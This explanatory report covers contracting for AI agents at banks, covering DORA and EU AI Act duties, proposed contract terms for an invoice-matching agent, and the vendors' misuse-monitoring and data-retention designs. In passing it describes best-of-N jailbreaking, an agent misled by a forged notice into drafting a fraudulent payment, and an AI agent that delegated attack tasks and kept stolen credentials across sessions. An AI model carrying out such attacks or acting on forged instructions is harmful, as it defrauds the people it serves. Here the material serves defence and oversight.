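The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes some contract terms compulsory. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. All their contracts for technology services must cover the return of data, rights to end the contract, and help during an incident, free or at a price agreed beforehand.

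DORA requires much more when a service supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, services or legal compliance. The firm, an auditor it appoints and its supervisors must then have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

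Anthropic's standard terms fall short of this. A customer can normally audit only once every 12 months, unless there are signs of a breach or a data protection regulator requires another audit. The audit concerns Anthropic's data protection commitments, and both sides must agree on its scope. Anthropic can end the contract with 30 days' notice, and can suspend the service if it reasonably believes that serving the customer would materially increase its costs. An EU bank that wanted to use Claude for a critical function would therefore need additional terms.

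The invoice agent may not qualify for these stronger rights. If it stops working, clerks can process the bank's own bills by hand for a week, which is inconvenient but poses little threat to the bank. An agent that handled customers' payments would be more likely to qualify. The bank makes this assessment itself and must be able to defend it to its supervisor. It shouldn't call the function critical just to gain bargaining power, because that label also brings extra duties for the bank.

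DORA also lets EU supervisors oversee the technology companies the financial sector depends on most. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This oversight puts more pressure on those vendors than one bank could, but supervisors look for risks to the whole sector and won't test an individual bank's settings.

The EU AI Act is less useful to a company that uses an agent to match invoices with purchase orders. Its main duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work, apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing whether a person can get credit but not matching invoices. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

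These duties give a buyer good reason to demand instructions, usable controls and exportable logs. If Microsoft deletes a customer's only record after 180 days, the customer could miss the six-month requirement by a few days. A customer can also take on heavier duties by accident. If the bank adapted a general-purpose agent to assess loan applicants, the Act could treat it as the provider of a high-risk system.

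The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for these duties. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the Council backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A bank planning such a system should confirm the date in the amended Act.

In the United States, federal buyers have the most specific rules. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to include contract terms that stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to avoid becoming dependent on one vendor. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies use to buy software, proposed a standard AI clause. The draft would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, barred training on government data, required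 contractors to report incidents within 72 hours and made them responsible for the AI companies whose services they used.

GSA published that text as a draft for comment, so a supplier or agency should rely on the version in its own contract rather than summaries of the draft. These terms give a private bank no rights, but the bank can cite the draft in a negotiation, because a vendor that accepts such a deadline for the government will find it harder to argue that the deadline is impossible.

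### Individual audits and pooled audits

Vendors have good reasons to resist audits by individual customers. If each of a vendor's 10,000 business customers sent an auditor for two days a year, about 90 auditors would be on site every working day. Charging customers for audits, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, covers the expense but doesn't give the vendor more engineers who can answer auditors' questions.

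Confidentiality is a stronger objection to audits. The machines that run the bank's agent may also process a competitor's documents, which the vendor has promised not to show anyone else. Audits can also weaken security. An inspector who learns how the vendor detects prompt injection, or where it stores model weights, has information that an attacker would want.

A pooled audit addresses much of this. Several customers appoint one team, agree on what it will examine, and share the cost and the findings. If 50 banks in the example above formed a group, the vendor would host one team instead of 50. The team can sign a confidentiality agreement and report whether a control worked without copying other customers' data. European banks and insurers have examined large cloud companies this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

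DORA's detailed rules allow pooled audits and let firms use certificates and the vendor's own audit reports. A firm that uses these certificates or reports for a critical function must check that they cover the relevant systems, and must keep the right to carry out its own audit. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the firm and the vendor can agree on another form of assurance.

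A pooled audit will probably examine what all the group's members use. It might test whether disabling an action works in general, but not one bank's own restriction on recipients. The team could cover more by creating a trial customer account on the live platform, disabling an action, instructing an agent to perform it and following the request through the vendor's internal logs. The account would contain only invented data, so other customers' confidentiality wouldn't be a good reason to refuse. The vendor would still have to guard against special treatment of the trial account, and the team could reduce that risk by not announcing which account it was using.

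### Five terms for the invoice agent

Lawyers report that some customers are getting more than the standard terms. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) describes a move towards clauses from outsourcing contracts, where a supplier takes over a whole business process and is responsible for the results. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports more deals that set accuracy thresholds and require vendors to correct shortfalls. Neither firm gives numbers, and their clients probably have more bargaining power than most customers.

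The bank could ask for the five terms below. The periods and amounts are starting points for negotiation, and a lawyer would have to adapt the wording.

| Term | How the bank would notice a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Settings.** "The agent will take only the actions we have switched on." | The target system's log shows an action the bank had disabled | Vendor repays the direct loss, up to five times the annual fees, and keeps the agent suspended until it fixes the fault |
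| **Changes.** "You will tell us 30 days before you change the model, the harness or its built-in instructions. You may make urgent security fixes at once and tell us within a day." | A regression test fails and the vendor, when asked, confirms a change | Vendor restores the old version for 60 days, or the bank leaves with a refund of prepaid fees |
| **Records.** "You will let us export every tool call within an hour, and you will keep the records for two years." | The nightly comparison finds a draft payment with no matching tool call | Vendor has five days to find the missing record; after that, both sides accept the bank's log as correct |
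| **Faults.** "You will tell us within 24 hours if you learn that a fault let agents exceed their settings, left gaps in the logs or exposed our tokens." | An outside researcher, a news report or an auditor reveals a fault the vendor knew about | No liability cap for losses between the missed deadline and the day the vendor tells the bank |
| **Stopping and leaving.** "You will stop the agent within five minutes of our instruction. If the contract ends, you will keep the service running for six months and return our records and settings." | A stop drill each quarter and a trial export each year | Vendor bears losses from anything the agent does after the five minutes; the bank pays no fees until a repeat drill succeeds |

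The term on settings wouldn't cover the forged notice. The bank allowed the agent to draft payments, and it drafted one, so the platform kept to the settings. Bristows' *Contracting for agentic AI and AI procurement* recommends that the contract separately address cases like this, where the agent acts within its technical permissions but outside what the customer intended. Buddle Findlay's *Agentic AI* recommends defining the permitted actions and stating the vendor's liability for unauthorised ones.

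For the invoice agent, the bank and the vendor could agree on a set of test invoices that includes forged notices, and on a minimum pass rate. If the agent fell below that rate, the vendor would have to fix the problem or let the bank leave the contract. A vendor might accept this more readily than unlimited responsibility for fraud, because it can run the same test before each release. It would want to exclude failures caused by the bank's instructions.

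The term on records follows advice from Lander & Rogers, an Australian law firm, that suppliers should have to keep comprehensive logs for a set period. Its remedy does not affect the vendor if the records are complete. Without that remedy, a missing record could help the vendor, since the bank would have to prove what happened using only its own log.

The bank should run a drill to test the contract's stopping term, because a request the vendor has promised to act on within five minutes could sit in a support queue overnight. Even if the drill succeeds, the bank should disable the agent's account on its own systems before calling the vendor.

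*Be Careful When Contracting Agentic AI to Mitigate Serious Risks* (Today's General Counsel) warns that audit rights and similar clauses give false security unless the customer puts resources into monitoring and enforcing them. The bank therefore needs a named employee who runs the comparisons and drills and knows which clause to invoke. Even then, enforcement can be slow. Anthropic's terms allow 45 days for informal talks before either side can start arbitration, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement allowed 60. A right to withhold fees or leave early is often more useful than a claim for damages, because the bank can use it without waiting for an arbitrator.

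Clifford Chance expects customers to have little room to negotiate over off-the-shelf tools, and more if they pay substantial sums or buy other services from the same supplier. A bank paying €40,000 a year may get none of these terms from a large vendor. If it can get only one, it should choose the notice of faults. The bank can limit payments in its own system, keep its own records and cut off the agent's account. But it cannot find out on its own when the platform has ignored another customer's settings.

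## Has pressure from buyers changed what platforms offer?

Large customers that all object to the same rule can achieve more than one small bank negotiating alone. In 2026, their objections helped change where Anthropic stores prompts and responses. There is much less evidence that buyers have won finer control over what agents may do.

Controlling stored data doesn't give a customer control over what an agent does. Even if the bank keeps every prompt in its own storage, under its own encryption key, the invoice agent can still draft a payment to a forged account number.

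### The 30-day rule

Anthropic was considering a change to its data retention rules well before customers heard about it. According to its safety roadmap, staff sent the company's leaders a report on 29 March 2026 about how keeping more data could improve Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic began keeping all prompts and responses on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days when it released the models on 9 June. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that this changed nothing for most organisations, whose data Anthropic already kept. The rule affected customers with zero data retention, including those that reached Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep their old terms on older models, but had to turn retention on to use Fable, for example in a separate workspace.

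Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it. Each access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic ran all of these protections itself, so customers had to trust that they worked.

The company's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. The whole series is plainly an attack, even if each request looks merely odd. If each version independently has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

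Agents add to the problem because they can spread work over many sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September. The operation targeted about 50 organisations and used an AI agent that passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

OpenAI accepts this reasoning too. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes her and a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its own rule would be unpopular and wrote that the rule posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

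### Why customers objected

Keeping a copy of a customer's data for 30 days can cause the customer trouble even if nobody reads it. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies report that they may have to notify all their own customers and update those customers' contracts if a supplier starts storing sensitive data. Some also report rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic's reviewers lack the clearance that these companies' own reviewers have for that work.

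Press reports support the claim that customers pushed back. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes business users' concerns about how Anthropic would store and review their information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the retention requirement made it hard for companies to use the models with sensitive information. Neither report shows how many customers refused to use Fable or how much revenue Anthropic lost.

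### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August, ten weeks after Anthropic's rule took effect. OpenAI described it as a way to look for misuse across requests while still offering zero data retention. It also said that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, evidently a criticism of Anthropic.

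The preview gave few technical details. OpenAI began a phased rollout to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's implementation guide. For a customer that provides its own storage, the system works like this:

1. A classifier refers an interaction for further checks, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft.
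3. The record expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index entry that points to the record, but no copy of the record.
5. Automated software looks for patterns across related interactions.
6. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

The customer can then investigate in its own systems. If OpenAI restricts the account and the customer thinks this is a mistake, the customer can share the relevant conversations in an appeal. If the customer has turned on its own encryption key, OpenAI cannot open the records with its key alone.

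Under "zero retention", some of the invoice agent's invoices would remain in encrypted records for a month, in storage that the bank owns. The bank has to include these records in its deletion rules and in its answers to suppliers who ask what data it holds about them. Convective makes the same point about compliance teams, who may think zero retention means no record at all.

OpenAI has also kept the right to offer less. OpenAI's guide to data controls describes two arrangements that can replace zero data retention for a particular customer and model, after written notice:

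- Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff don't review the content unless the law requires it.
- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

A bank that builds its agent around zero data retention should plan for the possibility that a new model won't offer it. Customers get advance notice, but the guide doesn't specify a minimum period.

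### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, along with Fable 5.1. Customers choose which of its three parts to enable: storage in their own cloud account, customer-managed keys, and review by software alone. A bank that wants to keep Anthropic's staff from reading its invoices should confirm that it has enabled software-only review, because storing the invoices in its own cloud account doesn't by itself prevent that.

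The monitor examines a rolling window of the customer's traffic. It looks for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it alerts the customer, whose own staff decide what to do.

The flag is a "Safety Case", which the customer can fetch from its storage or feed into its security software. Pogorelec reports that these cases contain no prompts or responses. An investigator at the bank would start with the case and then look up the conversations, which the bank also holds.

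If the customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's service, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data stays in that company's environment. The customer then relies on Amazon or Google as well as on Anthropic's design.

Anthropic needed almost three months to deliver a public version. Until then, it let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The invoice agent would be one such application. But Anthropic can change or withdraw this interim arrangement, and its real-time classifiers still check every request.

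Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system is in public beta and works with Anthropic's developer platform, including the version on Amazon, as well as with Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud. It does not yet support Microsoft Foundry, although Anthropic named it in September.

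The table compares the two designs as they stood in early December 2026.

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into storage | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects | A rolling window of prompts and responses |
| Where it sits | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft; OpenAI's own under Private Retention | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google |
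| Keys | Customer can add a key that OpenAI needs | Customer can use its own keys |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated monitor | Automated monitor run by Anthropic or the cloud company |
| What the vendor learns | Category and severity of an alert | Staff see no content; the announcement doesn't describe other signals |
| Who reviews an alert | Customer, though OpenAI can act on the signal | Customer |
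| What the vendor may withdraw | Zero data retention for a given customer and model | The interim zero-retention arrangement |
| Stage | Phased rollout since September | Public beta since late November |

### What the new designs leave on trust

Neither vendor has given up monitoring. The Stack points out that Anthropic still requires customers to store data that its systems can search for misuse. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, fairly describes the result as closer to "zero data custody" than to zero retention, because Anthropic has standing permission to read the data. The monitor has to decrypt the invoices to check them for misuse, so a customer-managed key doesn't hide them from it. The key does let the bank cut off later access, but the bank should ask what would happen to its use of the model if it did.

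Because the records are in its own cloud account, the bank can turn on access logging and see each time the vendor's software opens one, which it could not do when the vendor held the data. If the monitor read ten times as many records as usual one night, the bank could ask why.

But the bank can't see what the monitor does with a record after opening it. Anthropic promises that neither it nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data reaches the customer's storage. The bank can't confirm this from the storage log, because the vendor's systems handled the text before they wrote the record. According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made a similar criticism of OpenAI's system in August. He considered the design feasible but hard to verify.

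Critics also objected that nobody independent had audited either design, which still seems to be true in early December. OpenAI has published a technical white paper, but that is the vendor's own description. The lack of an audit is partly a matter of time, since an auditor who began even a three-month SOC 2 examination when Anthropic's public beta opened couldn't finish testing before late February 2027.

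An auditor could answer questions that customers can't, for example by sending invented conversations through a trial account and then searching the vendor's internal systems for leftover copies. Attestation could provide more continuous evidence if a vendor ran the monitor inside a trusted execution environment and let customers inspect the code. OpenAI is better placed to offer this because it already combines Private Safety Processing with its Private Inference pilot.

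Sending alerts to customers also creates a weakness for everyone else. The bank is the right party to warn if a thief has stolen its credentials, but if the customer is a front for attackers, a warning only tells them that someone has noticed. OpenAI's limited signal handles this case better because OpenAI can act on it without the customer's help. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to customers on the interim arrangement, and it restricts the new safeguards to organisations it considers eligible, which should exclude the most obvious front companies.

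Gogia argues that zero data retention does not remove the work of investigating incidents but shifts it to the customer. A large bank has a team that investigates alerts at night, but a company with two IT staff may not find a Safety Case until Monday morning, two days after a theft is complete.

### What large banks got and what others get

Anthropic says it designed the safeguards with more than 100 customers. It held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. One participant was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo.

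Eight of ARC's members worked on the design for months, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Scott DePasquale, who runs ARC, said they defined who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated review could see, and when a person could look. Few customers get to negotiate a vendor's architecture in that much detail.

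An ordinary business customer can benefit from these changes only if it qualifies. Anthropic's application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that completing the form doesn't guarantee access. A customer that doesn't qualify is still subject to the 30-day rule on Fable. OpenAI's approval requirement has a similar effect. Neither company extends its new system to consumer plans.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards, though customers pay their cloud company for storage and data transfers. If the invoice agent processes 1,000 invoices a night and each produces a megabyte of text, thirty nights produce about 30 gigabytes. Storing that would cost less than a dollar a month at Amazon's usual rate of around 2.3 cents per gigabyte. Setting up the keys and access rules, and paying people to review alerts, would cost far more.

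Vendor-hosted agents have gained fewer data-retention protections than direct calls to models. OpenAI's agents endpoint is ineligible for zero data retention, Private Retention and Safety Retention, so a customer that wants these protections still has to run its own agent harness.

The newest offer goes further for customers with enough money and space. On 2 December, Amazon announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories, sets of equipment that Amazon installs and manages (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). It also announced a version of Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock, which lets hosted agents stay within the customer's Amazon environment. Amazon aims the data-centre offer at regulated industries, but a small bank that processes a few hundred invoices a night is unlikely to buy it. Both products again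 mainly affect where data and software sit.

### Did customers or competitors change Anthropic's mind?

The evidence that customers influenced Anthropic is unusually good. Anthropic names them, and they describe what they asked for. Wells Fargo, for example, says the design provides "exactly what we asked for", with logs kept in an environment the bank manages, under its own keys. Anthropic chose which statements to publish, and a company that has just reversed an unpopular rule has good reason to say it was responding to customers. Still, several large banks would be unlikely to publicly support an invented account.

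Competition is another possible explanation, but Anthropic can't have started the work in response to OpenAI's preview. Its announcement came 13 days after the preview, which is too short a time to design storage, keys and monitoring for three cloud companies, and the banks had already been working with Anthropic for months. Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, said the company had spent hundreds of hours with customers on the alternative, according to TechFeed's summary of a CNBC report.

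Pressure from buyers may have affected the timing of Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and perhaps the interim arrangement. Anthropic announced the safeguards before they were ready and gave eligible customers zero data retention in the meantime. A company with no rival offering the same thing might have asked customers to wait until November. This is a guess, but it fits Anthropic's August prediction about what would happen if competitors didn't follow its rule.

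The two explanations, buyer pressure and competition between vendors, also depend on each other. A bank's threat to leave is more persuasive when another vendor has a comparable model and better terms. OpenAI says it heard customers "loud and clear" on the need for predictability, but it named none of them in its announcement, and it also had an obvious opportunity to win business from Anthropic.

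Regulation also mattered, mostly through customers. Banks need to satisfy their supervisors about who can see sensitive data, and they passed that requirement on to Anthropic. There is no sign that a regulator ordered either vendor to build these systems.

By September, vendors were treating such features as part of selling a model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that a successful release would now require both a more intelligent model and tools that addressed customers' concerns.

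### Has the pressure reached agents' permissions?

Evidence that buyers influenced agents' permissions would be convincing if, as in the case above, customers had made a specific demand before the change and the vendor had acknowledged it. None of the main candidates meets that standard as well as Anthropic's safeguards do.

Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, its system of accounts for agents, in May 2025, saying that organisations would soon have large numbers of agents and would need to see and manage them. Customers very likely raised this in private, but Microsoft also had a financial reason to build the controls whether or not anyone had asked for them. Agent 365, the control panel built on these accounts, launched at $15 per user per month, or $180,000 a year for a company that licenses 1,000 employees. A paid product can still respond to demand, since companies wouldn't buy it if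 they had no use for it.

Salesforce's best-known change came in September 2025, when it stopped most users from connecting outside applications that their administrator hadn't installed. The restriction addresses an attack in which thieves telephoned employees and talked them into approving a malicious application. This was a different attack from the theft of the Drift tokens, which happened shortly before the change. Salesforce appears to have announced the restriction in August, before the Drift theft became public.

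The restriction would have done little to stop the Drift thieves, who used tokens from an application that customers had knowingly connected. It doesn't limit what such an application can read. Salesforce responded directly to the theft by disabling Drift's connection and removing Drift from its app marketplace. In November 2025, Salesforce revoked the tokens of another supplier, Gainsight, after a similar intrusion that may have affected more than 200 customers' Salesforce accounts.

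Salesforce made a broader change in its spring 2026 release. Customers must now ask support before they can create the older type of connected application, and Salesforce steers them towards a newer type with stricter defaults. Security incidents are the most plausible cause of these changes. Customers' anger after the thefts must have added to the pressure, though Salesforce hasn't published anything like Anthropic's list of customers and their requests.

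Vendors sometimes have motives besides security for limiting connections. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its messaging service, to stop outside applications from copying messages in bulk for their own search tools. Salesforce cited data protection, but the change also hindered competitors that sell AI search, and some of their customers lost a feature they wanted.

OpenAI's limits on action parameters and connected content are the kind a bank would ask for. OpenAI has not publicly tied them to requests from particular customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether a large buyer insisted on them or OpenAI's product team expected buyers to want them. Its Custom Rules for dots are even harder to attribute to enterprise buyers, because they are for individual users.

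Standards work explains some of the progress in cross-application access, which lets a customer's identity provider approve connections centrally. Customers could not use it until Okta, Anthropic and Microsoft all supported the same token exchange. The companies would have needed a common protocol even without customer complaints, though customer demand is presumably one reason they paid for the work.

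### JPMorgan Chase's letter to its suppliers

The clearest public demand about delegation came from Patrick Opet, JPMorgan Chase's chief information security officer, who published an open letter to the bank's suppliers in late April 2025. He argued that modern online software uses access tokens to connect outside services directly to a company's internal systems, with too few checks in between. He gave the example of an AI calendar service with read-only access to corporate email. Anyone who breaks into that service can also read the email.

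Opet asked suppliers to give security at least as much priority as new features and to make secure settings the default. He wanted continuous evidence that controls work, which annual compliance checks don't provide. He also called for better authorisation methods, and pointed to confidential computing and to software that runs in the customer's own cloud. JPMorgan Chase's technology budget that year was about $18 billion, so suppliers had good reason to pay attention.

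Four months after Opet's letter, thieves broke into Drift, an AI service, and used its tokens to reach its customers' data. The theft closely matched his warning and supports his diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether suppliers acted on the letter.

Many security companies welcomed Opet's letter and used it to promote their products. Large platforms that changed how agents obtain access and gave the letter as their reason are much harder to find. Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID about three weeks after the letter, too soon for the letter to have prompted it. In June 2025 Okta introduced cross-application access, which addresses Opet's complaint about unchecked connections between applications, but work on the underlying proposal appears to go back to 2024, before the letter.

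The letter may have had a slower effect. A bank can put the same demands into questionnaires and contracts, and those negotiations rarely become public. JPMorgan Chase is one of the systemically important banks that Anthropic says it consulted. Keeping monitoring data in the customer's own cloud resembles one of Opet's suggestions, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the letter. Any connection would again concern where data is stored and who holds the keys.

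The table sets out the evidence for each change.

| Change | When | Reason the company gave | Did it publicly name buyers who asked? | Most plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Announced September 2026 | Monitoring without Anthropic holding the data | Yes | Customers' objections, strengthened by competition |
| Private Safety Processing | Previewed August 2026 | Monitoring that preserves zero data retention | No, though it cited customers in general | Competition and customers' wishes |
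| Entra Agent ID | Announced May 2025 | Growing numbers of agents to manage | No | Expected demand and product sales |
| Salesforce's limits on connected applications | September 2025 and spring 2026 | Security | No | Attacks on customers |
| OpenAI's limits on parameters and content | 2026 | Control for administrators | No | Unclear |
| Cross-application access | Announced June 2025; stable in MCP June 2026 | Central approval of connections | No | Standards work and expected demand |

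Large customers often tell a vendor's sales staff what they need, and neither side has much reason to publish the conversation, so buyers may have made requests that left no public record. The table therefore shows only that buyers' influence is well documented for data custody and mostly inferred for permissions.

### Why storage may be easier to win

Anthropic's rule took away something customers already had. Banks had approved Claude on the basis of zero data retention, and the newest model no longer met their requirements. They could all make the same complaint at once, and Anthropic could see which customers stayed on older models. Finer permissions are different because most customers never had them and have built their processes to work without them.

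One storage design can also serve many customers. A law firm, a drug company and a bank can all protect their different secrets with a private storage account and an encryption key. Their demands about agents' actions have much less in common. The bank may want to cap payments, the law firm to keep an agent out of one client's files, and the drug company to have a scientist approve any change to trial data.

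Model developers can't meet many of these demands alone, because the system an agent acts on has to define and enforce the most detailed limits. But Anthropic could move its monitoring data with help from three cloud companies that already sold storage and keys.

A small company may gain more from a change in defaults after an incident than from a concession that a large bank negotiates. Anthropic worked for months with some of the world's largest banks, then made its safeguards available to customers that applied and qualified. Salesforce applied its restriction on uninstalled applications to customers of every size, including those with no security team to ask for it.

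A group like ARC could try the same approach with permissions if its request were narrow enough. For example, its members could ask the makers of payment systems to accept tokens that specify an amount and a recipient, which an IETF standard already allows. Banks are among those companies' most important customers, and each would ask for the same few fields. Such tokens would do more to limit what a misled invoice agent could do than any change in where Anthropic or OpenAI keeps its prompts.
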